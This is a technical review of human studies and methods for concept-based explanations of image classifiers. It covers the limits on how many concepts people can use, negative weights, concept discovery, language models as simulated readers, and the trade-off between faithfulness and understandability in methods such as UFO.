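The participants were crowdworkers in the United States. On average they rated their knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5, between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which used either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example photographs for each scene type. For the groups shown concepts, the task had three steps.

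1. The participant looked at a photograph and ticked every concept on the list that seemed to be in it.
2. A program used the ticks to compute a score for each of four candidate scenes, which had letters instead of names. The scores came from logistic regressions like the ones described earlier.
3. The participant chose the scene that the classifier had probably predicted.

People in the example group compared the photograph with ten pictures that the classifier had assigned to each scene, instead of ticking anything. All groups worked with the same photographs, half from homes and hotels and half from shops, markets, towns and commercial buildings.

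| | Examples | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Photographs per person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Median time per photograph | 11.6 s | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Concepts recognised | none to tick | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Correct predictions | 60.0% | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% |

"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of a photograph's labelled concepts that people ticked. Guessing would get 25% of predictions right. With 32 concepts, ten photographs per person took too long and were overwhelming, so the researchers halved that number and recruited twice as many people for that group.

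Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people get worse at recognising concepts as the list grows, and that concepts have little or no advantage over examples for predicting the classifier's output.

### Is 32 a limit?

The results don't change abruptly at 32 concepts. The median times lie almost on a straight line, at about 8 seconds for the photograph plus 1.2 seconds for each concept. For 16 concepts, the line gives 27.0 seconds, and the measured time was 27.5. Recall fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts but by only 4.2 between 16 and 32. The share of correct predictions hardly changed. Since 32 was the longest list in the task, the experiment couldn't show whether people do worse with 64.

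The steady accuracy is weak evidence that people can follow 32 concepts, though. For the three concept groups, the researchers based the published figures on the scene that scored highest given the concepts each participant ticked, not on the participants' own guesses. A program did the adding and comparing, so the accuracy depends only on which boxes people ticked. Someone who ticked carefully without understanding the formulas would have got the same result as someone who understood them fully.

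Recall fell but accuracy didn't, probably because the extra concepts in a long list have such small weights that overlooking a few of them seldom changes which scene scores highest.

The groups were also small, with 25 or 50 people each, and accuracy varied widely within them. The standard deviation was between 22 and 27 points in the concept groups and 30 in the example group. As a result, the 1.2-point difference in accuracy between 8 and 32 concepts has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and the 4.8-point advantage of eight concepts over examples has a margin of about 15. The study could easily have missed a real loss of ten points from longer lists, or a real gain from using concepts at all. The 14.9-point fall in recall from 8 to 32 concepts is better established, with a margin of about 13, if the published spreads describe differences between people.

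The choice of photographs favours short explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which entering the correct labels into the explanation gives the classifier's prediction. This was a sensible way to isolate human error, but it removes the main benefit of a longer formula, a more frequent match with the classifier. Suppose that a formula with 8 concepts matches the classifier on 50% of all photographs and one with 32 concepts on 65% (invented figures). If people succeed on 64.8% and 63.6% of the matching photographs, respectively, they get 32% of all photographs right with the short formula and 41% with the long one, not counting any they get right by luck when the formula doesn't match.

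The number 32 is also the length of the list of boxes, not of any one formula. The practice screen had 11 concepts, but one scene's formula used eight of them and another used only two. A person reading the explanation for a single scene may therefore see far fewer terms than the list contains.

Other researchers tend to leave out these details when they use the result. Canizales and colleagues describe 32 as a strict upper bound that matches human preferences, and say that people were most accurate with eight concepts. The second claim rests on the difference of 1.2 points. This does no harm in their case, because most of their explanations have eight concepts or fewer.

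A better test of the limit would include 64 concepts, use photographs that the explanation gets wrong as well as right, and report people's own predictions. It would also count false ticks. Recall does not include them, so a participant who ticked every box would score 100%.

### What people choose and what helps them

The figure of 32 comes mostly from the second part of the study, where participants chose how long an explanation should be. They saw an explanation of the scene type "embassy" with different numbers of concepts, and a bar chart of how often explanations of each length match the classifier, with longer ones matching more often.

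| Concepts | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 12% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 6% |

Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a clear majority chose 16 or fewer. Some wanted the most correct explanation, others the shortest, and one chose 16 because the gain beyond that looked small. If the surrogate's match with the classifier had kept rising steeply up to 64 concepts, more people might have accepted 64. The answers therefore describe a trade-off for one surrogate, made by people who had worked with at most one of the lengths. The most popular answer was also the middle option, which tends to attract people who have no strong view. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults would accept longer explanations than lay users.

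An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. In their 2018 paper on Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou and colleagues showed raters one photograph with one prediction and two explanations, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B". Raters judged on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable, though both were the same network. For each network and each pair of explanation methods, at least 40 people made 200 judgements. Interpretable Basis Decomposition gave up to four heatmaps, each with a concept's name, while the older heatmap methods gave one. On average, raters preferred the longer explanation, which surprised the researchers, although some liked the single heatmap because it was simpler.

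The two results are compatible, because "longer" meant four pictures instead of one, and four is the shortest option that Ramaswamy and colleagues offered. People may well want more than one concept but fewer than 64. The raters may also have liked the names rather than the length. Zhou and colleagues' method also beat explanations built from Network Dissection, which had several named heatmaps, so length can't be the only reason it won.

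A more serious problem is that raters never had to use the explanation. One preferred Robot B because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room", a judgement a person could make without learning anything about the network. If a network relies on something absurd, such as an aeroplane in a picture of a crosswalk, a faithful explanation will look unreasonable, and raters will prefer an unfaithful one that mentions road markings.

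Such judgements still carry some information about which network is more accurate. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the same method to explain two networks that had made the same prediction. Raters tended to find ResNet50's explanations more reasonable than those of three less accurate networks, and about as reasonable as those of a mirror-image copy of ResNet50. For this purpose, their method worked about as well as Grad-CAM, a single-heatmap method, or slightly better.

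Newer studies also find a gap between trusting an explanation and benefiting from it. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, showed 50 people the concepts that various bottleneck models had used for a photograph, with each concept's contribution in green or red. Each person judged whether the model had classified the photograph correctly, for 30 photographs. Their average confidence, which the researchers call trust, rose with precision, the share of the displayed concepts that are really in the photograph (correlation 0.94). But models that classified more accurately tended to get slightly less trust. People apparently checked whether the concepts fitted the photograph and took a good fit as a sign that the prediction was right, even though a model can use wrong concepts and still be accurate.

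Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested whether concepts improve people's own decisions. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs, and 104 lay people each played 15 games of blackjack, with a bottleneck model suggesting answers or moves. Some groups also saw the model's concepts and could change them. People agreed more with the concept models than with an ordinary network, but their choices were not significantly more accurate. They sometimes trusted the model when it was wrong. Only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 lay people who could change concepts ever did so.

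### Why an explanation is hard to follow

A single limit on the number of concepts doesn't account for differences in their difficulty. Eight obscure concepts can be harder to use than 20 familiar ones, and shortening the list helps only if people are struggling because it is too long.

#### Too many terms

People take more time over longer explanations. Experiments with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, show the same pattern as the scene study. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that people took longer over longer or more complicated explanations and liked them less, but their accuracy hardly changed. Adding lines to search through slowed them down most.

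Grouping concepts under one name, such as replacing "bed, pillow and eiderdown" with "bedding", may not help people follow an explanation. In the 2018 experiments, people were slower when the explanation defined a name for a combination of conditions than when it repeated the combination in full, presumably because they had to look up what the name stood for. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) sets out the opposite hypothesis for decision sets, that naming a recurring combination should make people faster. A familiar word like "bedding" needs less looking up, so the experimental result may not fully apply to it.

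Researchers often justify short explanations by the limits of working memory, as *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* does. The best-known limit comes from the psychologist George Miller. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) summarises it as at most five to nine "chunks" of information considered at once, where a chunk is anything a person treats as one unit. If this limit applied directly, people would have had trouble with 16 concepts and failed with 32.

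The limit on working memory doesn't apply directly, because the list stays in view. A participant can check for a bed, tick the box and forget about beds. No one has to hold 32 concepts in mind, and a program keeps the total. Participants took an almost constant 1.2 seconds per concept, as one would expect if they were working down a list.

Memory matters more when the reader has to compare several formulas without a program, or recall an explanation later to predict what the classifier will do with a new photograph. It also matters when part of the explanation is hidden. Furby and colleagues cite the 32-concept finding to explain why they put concepts in a scrollable list, so that people see fewer at first. This makes the screen less crowded, but anyone comparing a concept at the top with one at the bottom has to remember one while scrolling to the other.

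*Clarity* offers some evidence that length matters less than correctness. When Panousis and Marcos allowed for their overall quality measure, the number of displayed concepts had no detectable effect on trust. The models in their paper differ widely in this respect, from about 6 active concepts for a bird photograph to about 56. But the test isn't a clean one. Their quality measure is

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

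where S is sparsity (the share of concepts not in use), P is precision and A is classification accuracy. Sparsity is already part of Clarity, so allowing for Clarity removes some of the effect that the researchers were looking for. The models also differed in which concepts they used, not only in how many. Cutting one model's list to several lengths would separate the two.

#### Terms that are hard to spot

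The fall in recall from 71.7% to 56.8% may be due to overload, to the harder words in the longer lists, or to both. Explanations with few concepts tend to use common, large things such as walls, sky, floors and trees. The 32-concept screen that Ramaswamy and colleagues print adds "ashcan", "awning", "pedestal", "bucket" and "trade name". People can easily overlook a bucket in a street scene, and some may not know that an ashcan is a dustbin.

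These harder words alone could explain the drop. Suppose that a photograph contains four of the eight common concepts and four of the 24 added ones. If people recognise 71.7% of the common ones, however long the list is, and 42% of the added ones, their average falls to 57% with 32 concepts, even though they are just as attentive. Comparing recall for the same eight concepts when they appear alone and among 24 others would show whether length itself lowers recall. The data should already exist if the eight concepts also appear in the longer lists.

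Some of the participants' apparent mistakes may also be differences in naming. Their ticks are scored against ADE20k's labels, and people who label those photographs often disagree with one another. A participant who sees a van and ticks "car" but not "van" gets a lower recall score, although the error has little to do with understanding the explanation. Every photograph in the study would have given the right scene if the ticks had matched the labels, so all the wrong predictions in the concept groups come from differences between what participants ticked and what the annotator marked.

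#### Negative weights

The instructions in the 125-person study include an example that shows how one overlooked concept can mislead. The formula for "golf course" adds up these points for the concepts in a photograph and always includes the constant:

| Grass | Sky | Person | Road | Wall | Building | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.61 | +1.85 | +1.03 | −0.87 | −1.75 | −1.94 | +3.71 |

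For a photograph with grass and sky, the score is 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. A second photograph, with a building, sky, a person and a road, scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so the prediction is "street". If a participant misses the building, the score for "golf course" rises to 5.72. The score for "street" probably falls, since buildings are common in streets, and the prediction may change.

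Overlooking a concept with a positive weight intuitively makes a scene look less likely, but overlooking one with a negative weight makes it look more likely, and the reader has no visible reason to suspect a mistake. To avoid this, people have to search carefully for concepts that count against the scene.

Negative weights also make the explanation awkward to put into words, because the absence of a building in the first photograph counts in favour of "golf course" but adds nothing to the sum of 8.17. Zhou and colleagues left negative weights out to make explanations easier to understand. This probably helps, but neither of the two scene studies tested it. All three concept groups in the later study had negative weights, and a program did the subtraction for them. To measure how much harder negative weights make a formula to follow, a study could give one group a formula with negative weights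 and another a formula of the same length without them, and have both groups do their own sums.

#### Terms that seem irrelevant or wrong

Scene classifiers that predict concepts first often pick concepts that are easy to understand but make no sense for the photograph. Panousis and Marcos tested such models on SUN, a collection of scene photographs with 102 labelled attributes. In one model that used CLIP to score the attributes, about 44 were active for a typical photograph, but people had marked only four or five of those as present, so a reader of its explanations has to get past roughly 40 wrong terms to find the right ones. This model had the highest classification accuracy, 60.5%, of the six built on the same version of CLIP. The model with the highest precision of the six used about 14 attributes, of which four or five were right, and its accuracy was 52.2%.

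Two experiments by psychologists in Dresden suggest that readers treat such terms as a warning about the classifier only when the error concerns something they already consider important. The warning would be useful in other cases too.

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Müller chose all the system's decisions and explanations by hand. Each explanation was a set of five image snippets showing what the system had supposedly recognised in a photograph, such as one of someone walking on the tracks.

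| Concept | What the five snippets show | Mean rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing | 31.9 |

Participants rated the generalisation lower than the precise concept and no better than the consistently wrong action. Müller had expected them to value it, because a system that recognises "being on the tracks" has identified what makes the situation dangerous. When participants described the snippets in their own words, nearly everyone mentioned where the people were relative to the tracks, but for the generalisation and the consistently wrong action, only about 36% of the descriptions mentioned what the people were doing. Many participants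 may not have noticed that the action was wrong.

People's ratings depended even more on whether they agreed with the decision than on the explanation. If they agreed, they gave irrelevant concepts an average of 44 or 51 points, depending on the decision. If they disagreed, they gave even precise concepts only 41 or 33. This suggests that explanations may not expose a system that is right for the wrong reasons, because readers agree with its answers in those cases.

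In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested such a case more directly. They showed 59 people a similar simulated system and varied whether four features stayed the same across the concept images. Three of the features matter for danger, but the fourth, the background, does not. If all the images share a background, the system may have learned to recognise a place instead of a danger.

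| Feature | Rating when it stays the same | Rating when it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants did not rate varied backgrounds significantly differently from repeated ones. They should have preferred varied backgrounds, and the instructions had warned them that images which are too similar raise doubts about how the system will perform on new ones. Of the 59 participants, 40 (67.8%) rated the two within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred varied ones. The backgrounds all came from one railway testing site and differed only superficially, so the repetition was perhaps easy to miss.

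Both experiments used unnamed sets of images, so people had to work out the common feature themselves. A written list of concepts might work better, since "gravel" or "fence" in an explanation of danger is hard to overlook. Neither experiment tested such a list, so this is a guess. Even if people notice the word, they still have to conclude that it doesn't belong in the explanation.

### Telling concepts apart

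When a method discovers its own concepts, people first have to recognise what each concept is. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people, comparing its own method, HU-MCD, with two earlier ones. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five sets of example regions, each set representing a concept for the same class of object. They had to choose the set to which the highlighted region belonged. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task with 58 people to test a method that starts from phrases written by a language model and looks for matching image regions.

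| Study | Method | Correct choices | Concepts people found recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues | HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| | ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| | MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |
| Elisha and colleagues | ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| | ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| | MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Participants would score 20% on average by guessing. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded those who scored below that, which raises all their figures a little. The scores for ConEx and HU-MCD can't be meaningfully compared, because they were never tested in the same experiment and the results for ACE, which was tested in both studies, differ by more than 15 points.

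People found half or more of MCD's concepts recognisable but could seldom tell which one a region belonged to. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class look very alike. When they counted only concepts that people described distinctly, MCD's share fell from 50.3% to 38.4%, while HU-MCD's fell only from 67.1% to 61.0%. Named lists have the same weakness when they include both "armchair" and "chair", or "counter", "countertop" and "work surface", because readers understand each word but can't tell which one to choose.

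The comparison also shows that agreement with the network is a poor guide to how readable the concepts are. In the SURF tests described earlier, MCD and HU-MCD both agreed with the network on the top class more than 99% of the time. Yet people were more than twice as good at recognising HU-MCD's concepts as MCD's.

Neither study tells us how many concepts people can use. Every question had five candidates, and nobody had to predict a classifier's output.

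### Can language models stand in for readers?

Human studies are slow and expensive, although the 125-person study cost only about $800. Some researchers now give the explanation to a language model instead and measure how well the model predicts the classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice for text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography.

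The language models mostly solved the classification task themselves and made little use of the explanation. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a model that always gave the true answer would have agreed with it 50% of the time. Given only a description of the task and the class names, the models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they shared at least 40% of its errors. Adding explanations usually raised agreement only slightly. In one case, an explanation that linked dentists to teeth and dentistry scored 0.712, the same as one that listed professors and scholarship as evidence against "dentist".

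An explanation can give away the class names even if a study hides them, much as Ramaswamy and colleagues did by labelling scenes with letters. Poché and colleagues tried a worthless explanation that only states the real name of the predicted class, and it beat every genuine method. In a scene study, a language model would infer from "Scene A = 4.2 × bed + …" that A is the bedroom. It could then recognise a bedroom in the photograph and ignore the rest of the formula. People can take the same shortcut, and the example group in the 125-person study probably did, since ten pictures of bedrooms make it obvious what the letter stands for.

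The tests used four fairly small language models. Stronger ones would probably follow complicated explanations better, but they would also be better at classifying the input themselves, so they could still predict the classifier's output without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend testing mainly on the classifier's errors, which reduces this problem.

Researchers have to test people to learn how many concepts they are willing and able to check. A language model is a poor substitute, even when it does use the explanation, because it can read 64 terms as easily as eight and doesn't get bored, give up, or overlook a bucket in a long list. Researchers can use a model before a human study to find out whether an explanation gives away the hidden answer.

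## Shortening an explanation and what it costs

A surrogate can use few concepts for each scene type and still use many overall. The L1 penalty, which ELUDE uses, shortens the formula for each scene type separately. With this penalty, the formula for "bedroom" might keep bed and pillow, "kitchen" stove and sink, and "street" car and road. Each formula has only two concepts, but a person has to look for six concepts to tell the three scenes apart.

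A grouped penalty treats all the weights of one concept as a unit, so it drops a concept from every formula at once. For example, it might keep only bed, stove and road. All three formulas can then use all three concepts, so each formula gets longer while the number of different concepts falls from six to three.

The total number of concepts grows quickly. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues list at most five leading concepts for each of 16 scene groups. Those lists contain 20 different concepts, and the complete formulas use 29. The explanations tested in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* use five concepts for each of 101 object classes, or 505 in total.

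The 20 scene types for which Ramaswamy and colleagues print two sets of lists in *UFO* show the difference between the two limits. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which chooses concepts for each scene type separately, has seven concepts per list and 118 different ones overall. UFO, which uses a grouped penalty, has eight per list but only 35 overall. (The main experiments allow 32, so this comparison may have used slightly different settings.)

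Someone checking one predicted scene for one photograph needs only that scene's list of concepts, but someone comparing several candidate scenes has to check the whole set.

### How UFO builds an explanation

UFO makes the trade-off between understandability and faithfulness adjustable. An explanation has three parts:

1. A function h_conc turns the network's features f(x) into a score for each concept.
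2. A selection S keeps K concepts and discards the others.
3. A function h_pred turns the remaining concept scores into class scores.

Both functions are weighted sums in the experiments. Ramaswamy and colleagues set K to 16 for the indoor/outdoor classifier and to 32 for finer classifiers, citing their earlier study of how many concepts people can handle.

The user then chooses how much of the classifier's output the explanation has to match.

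| Level of faithfulness | What the explanation has to match |
|---|---|
| Most faithful (FFF) | All outputs, for every possible image |
| Somewhat faithful (FF) | All outputs, for the probe images |
| Least faithful (F) | Only the predicted class, for the probe images |

Nobody can fit an explanation to every possible image, so the experiments cover only FF and F.

The user also chooses how to encode a concept. In the most understandable setting (UUU), the explanation records a bed as present or absent. In the middle setting (UU), it uses a probability, such as 0.74. In the least understandable setting (U), it uses an unbounded number, such as 1.05, which corresponds to that same probability. The numbers 6 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9999, so a difference that is clear in unbounded numbers nearly disappears in probabilities and is lost entirely in yes-or-no labels.

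The fitting program minimises

λ₁ × L_mimic + λ₂ × L_align

L_mimic measures how far the explanation is from the classifier. If F(x) is the classifier's full output and y(x) is its predicted class, then

FF: L_mimic = Σₓ ‖ F(x) − h_pred( S h_conc( f(x) ) ) ‖

F: L_mimic = Σₓ CE( y(x), h_pred( S h_conc( f(x) ) ) )

where CE is the cross-entropy used in ELUDE. For the probability setting, the program converts the concept scores to probabilities before applying h_pred. L_align is another cross-entropy, which measures how well the concept scores agree with people's labels on the probe images. It gives the score called "bed" a reason to respond to beds.

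To select K of the C available concepts, the program adds up each concept's squared weights over all the classes. It penalises only the C − K concepts with the smallest sums, gradually strengthening the penalty until their weights reach zero. Because the penalty starts weak, any concept can still be selected early in training.

The most understandable setting replaces h_conc(f(x)) with people's labels, so the explanation does not use the network's features. A weight on "bed" then describes only how the classifier's output varies with a human label. Someone also has to label each new photograph before the explanation can predict anything about it.

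UFO defines understandability by an explanation's format. Its experiments don't test whether people understand a yes-or-no explanation better than one with probabilities, although this seems likely. They also use the same number of concepts in every explanation of a given classifier, so the results show what is lost by simplifying the format but not by shortening the list.

### Distance from the classifier's output

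Ramaswamy and colleagues report the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the classifier's. Lower is better.

| Encoding | Indoor/outdoor, fitted to all outputs | Indoor/outdoor, fitted to predicted class | 16 groups, fitted to all outputs | 16 groups, fitted to predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
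| Unbounded number | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For the 20 most common scene types in the probe dataset, yes-or-no labels gave distances of 4.12 when fitted to all outputs and 60.43 when fitted to the predicted class. Unbounded numbers gave 2.20 and 23.80, respectively.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are less faithful. The evidence is fairly good when the explanation is fitted to all the outputs. Unbounded numbers, the least understandable option, then always give the smallest distance, although probabilities do worse than yes-or-no labels for the indoor/outdoor classifier. The pattern doesn't hold when the explanation is fitted only to the predicted class. Unbounded numbers then give the largest distance for the indoor/outdoor classifier, and probabilities do best for the 16 groups.

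The distances for explanations fitted to the predicted class are hard to interpret. Two sets of probabilities can be at most 1.41 apart, so these distances are presumably between raw scores. Adding the same amount to all of a surrogate's scores can increase such a distance, as it can SURF's score error, without changing the surrogate's probabilities. Such a shift doesn't change the cross-entropy, and exaggerating the gap between the scores often lowers it. A large distance may therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

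This also gives explanations fitted to all outputs a nearly automatic advantage, since they were trained to reduce the distance that the table reports. The indoor/outdoor explanation with probabilities is an odd exception, with a distance of 6.79 when it is fitted to all outputs and 5.00 when it is not. Some of the figures probably depend on how well the training went. The share of matching predictions, or SURF's probability error, would be a fairer comparison.

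Unbounded scores have another advantage, which doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. The network's final layer is a weighted sum of features, and so is an explanation built from unbounded concept scores. With 32 scores and only 20 outputs, some choice of weights reproduces the final layer exactly, whatever the scores are named. L_align discourages this, but the researchers chose its strength, λ₂, by how well the explanation matched the classifier, not by whether the names were accurate. The researchers also suggest that continuous scores can contain information about other concepts, including unlabelled ones. The lower distance may therefore come partly from scores that mean less than their names suggest.

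### Six explanations of one bedroom classifier

The settings change the chosen concepts even more than they change the distances. These are the three concepts with the largest weights, positive or negative, for "bedroom":

| Encoding | Fitted to all outputs | Fitted to predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| Probability | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
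| Unbounded number | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

The lists "bed, building, pillow" (building counts against "bedroom") and "cap, buffet, saucepan" both explain the same classifier, using the same photographs and human labels. Someone who saw only the first list might decide that the classifier recognises bedrooms much as people do, while someone who saw only the second might decide that it is broken.

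The absence of "bed" from the bedroom list probably doesn't mean that the bed is unimportant. In the same setting, "bed" is among the three leading concepts for kitchens and conference rooms. The grouped penalty keeps a concept for all scene types or for none, so "bed" must have been available to the bedroom formula too, but three other concepts had larger weights.

Cross-entropy can produce such weights. If none of the training photographs with a saucepan is labelled "bedroom", making the saucepan's weight more negative always lowers the loss slightly, so the weight keeps falling until training stops. The weight for "bed" settles at a moderate value because beds also appear in hotel rooms and hostels. Weights that keep growing in size would also help explain the distance of 60.43.

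A large weight on a rare concept affects few photographs. If "saucepan" has a weight of −8 and occurs in 20 of the 11,839 training images, its average contribution is −0.014. If "bed" has a weight of +4 and occurs in 2,000 images, its average contribution is 0.68, about 50 times as large in magnitude (the weights and counts are invented). Ranking concepts by average contribution would probably make some of these lists look much less odd.

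Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the top ten concepts for each class between every pair of settings. The median overlap was one concept for individual scene types and for the 16 groups, and two for indoor and outdoor. Some of this disagreement may arise because each encoding has its own concept list. Repeating one setting with a different random start would show how much overlap to expect when nothing important has changed.

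Methods can give similar explanations when they are applied to nearly the same question with plenty of examples. UFO's version of unit naming ranked Network Dissection's name first for eight of ten units in the network and second for the other two. UFO's concepts also overlapped more with ELUDE's for scene groups that were common in the probe dataset.

A reader with a single explanation therefore needs to know what it was fitted to match and how it encodes concepts. The listed concepts were useful under those conditions, but the reader can infer very little from a concept's absence, because another concept may have taken its place or it may have fallen just below the cutoff.

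Voting among the six explanations wouldn't solve the problem. Only "counter" and "wardrobe" appear twice in the bedroom table, while "bed" appears once. For each repeated concept, the two lists that include it have the same encoding. The lists can help in choosing which objects to remove from photographs, but the removal test is still necessary.

### Does a longer list match better?

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja gave seven methods increasing numbers of concepts to explain an object classifier. They measured each explanation with SURF, which compares all the class scores and probabilities.

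| Method | Effect of adding concepts |
|---|---|
| CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP, ICE | Little improvement, or a worse result on at least one measure |
| Sparse autoencoder | Improvement at first, then ups and downs |
| MCD, HU-MCD | Steady improvement that levels off |

HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts. Comparing methods at a single number of concepts could therefore lead a reader who needs a different number to choose the wrong method. Earlier papers mostly set this number arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for CRAFT and ACE.

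Extra concepts can make an explanation less faithful. One likely reason is that SURF uses each method's own importances without refitting them. Suppose the classifier's score is 4 and a bed concept already accounts for all of it. If the method adds a headboard concept that responds to nearly the same thing and contributes 3, the surrogate's score rises to 7 and the error rises from 0 to 3. A regression that refits all its weights would avoid this. It could give the headboard a weight of zero, so adding concepts can't worsen its best fit on the training images.

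Kumar and Ahuja suggest stopping where the curve levels off. This is a sensible way to choose a length, but it doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because the curve can level off while the error is still large. The curves also don't show how many Broden concepts to use for scenes. Finding that number would require refitting a scene surrogate at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts and plotting the error next to people's performance with the same lists.

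### Listing only what matters in one photograph

Most of a class's concepts are irrelevant to any one picture in that class. The photograph in the earlier bedroom example contained six of the 37 concepts in the formula. Showing only those six shortens the explanation without changing the surrogate's score.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* gives a reason for limiting concepts per decision instead of per class. ImageNet's "pineapple" class includes peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. A class may need many concepts to cover such different pictures, even if each picture needs only a few. With a limit of five per class, a classifier with three classes could use at most 15 concepts in total.

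To build their own models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in an existing network. A language model named these directions as concepts and labeled example images with them. The researchers then trained a new classifier to predict the concepts and use them to choose a class. They adjusted the classifier until five concepts, on average, covered at least 95% of the contributions to a class score.

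| Task | Concepts available | Original network's accuracy | Accuracy with five contributing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 278 | 76.67% | 73.70% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.37% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.15% | 72.18% |

Limiting each decision to a short list of concepts reduced accuracy by three to seven percentage points. These figures come from rebuilt classifiers, so they don't show how well a list of five concepts would explain the original network. None of the tasks involves scenes.

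Short lists can also be meaningless. The researchers tested an earlier bottleneck method that labels each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it. On birds, it came close to the original network's accuracy with about 1.5 concepts per decision, even when random words replaced the concepts, because each "concept" had in effect become a class label. When they labelled every concept on images of all classes, accuracy fell sharply and real concepts did slightly better than random words at low counts.

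The number of concepts that matter also depends on the chosen coverage. In the earlier photograph, the contributions were bed +4.2, windowpane +0.8, chair −0.8, curtain −0.3, wall −0.3 and ceiling +0.2. Their absolute values add up to 6.6. Two concepts are enough to cover 75% of this total, but covering 95% takes five.

Absent objects also contribute to the score if the surrogate subtracts each label's average from its value. If sofas appear in 20% of photographs and the sofa label has a weight of −1.3, the absence of a sofa contributes −1.3 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.26. The predictions stay the same once the constant is adjusted, but the explanation now includes "no sofa". The per-decision models in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* work roughly this way and list such evidence as "NOT" followed by the concept.

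Showing only the top of a ranked list works poorly when the concepts overlap. The three highest-scoring concepts might be bed, headboard and pillow, which convey much the same information. A program that chooses the concepts together can prefer bed, wardrobe and curtain. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) offers some evidence from tissue images that choosing concepts together works better. Scoring each concept separately recovered the expected concepts no better than chance, with a score of about 0.09, while methods that rebuilt the image features from a small set of concepts scored about 0.5. One of these methods had a target of 25 concepts for each small piece of an image, which is still a lot to read.

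### Using broader names

The 37-concept bedroom formula includes four kinds of seat (sofa, chair, armchair and ottoman), four pieces of tableware with negative weights (drinking glass, plate, bowl and tray), three lights, two tables and two window coverings. Merging each group under one name would shorten the formula to 27 concepts, which is still more than most participants in the 125-person study wanted.

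How much information is lost depends on how different the merged concepts are. All four seats count against "bedroom", with weights from −0.5 to −1.3, so "seating" is a reasonable summary. Among the window coverings, "blind" has a weight of +0.7 and "curtain" −0.3. A single weight for both would hide this difference, though it may be an accident of the fit. Refitting the formula with the merged labels and comparing how well the old and new formulas match the classifier on new photographs would show whether anything useful was lost.

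Recent bottleneck models build levels of generality into the classifier. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) has a general level, which it compares to a novice, and a more detailed one. Each level has its own concepts and class labels, so a broad prediction gets a broad explanation. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the classes in a tree and assigns concepts to its branching points, so a prediction relies mainly on the concepts along its path. For scenes, the first branch might separate indoors from outdoors, and the model would then check for beds and stoves only in the indoor photographs.

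Such explanations can contradict themselves by reporting a school but no building. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this with

consistency = 1 − (cases with the narrow concept but not the broad one) / (cases with the narrow concept)

If "school" is active 100 times and "building" is inactive in 30 of those cases, the consistency is 70%. A model that activated every concept would score 100%, so the paper compares models with similar numbers of active concepts. On ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the paper's method more than doubled the consistency of an ordinary label-free model at the tightest limit. The explanations are more coherent, but they can still be wrong, since "school" and "building" can both be active in a photograph of a forest.

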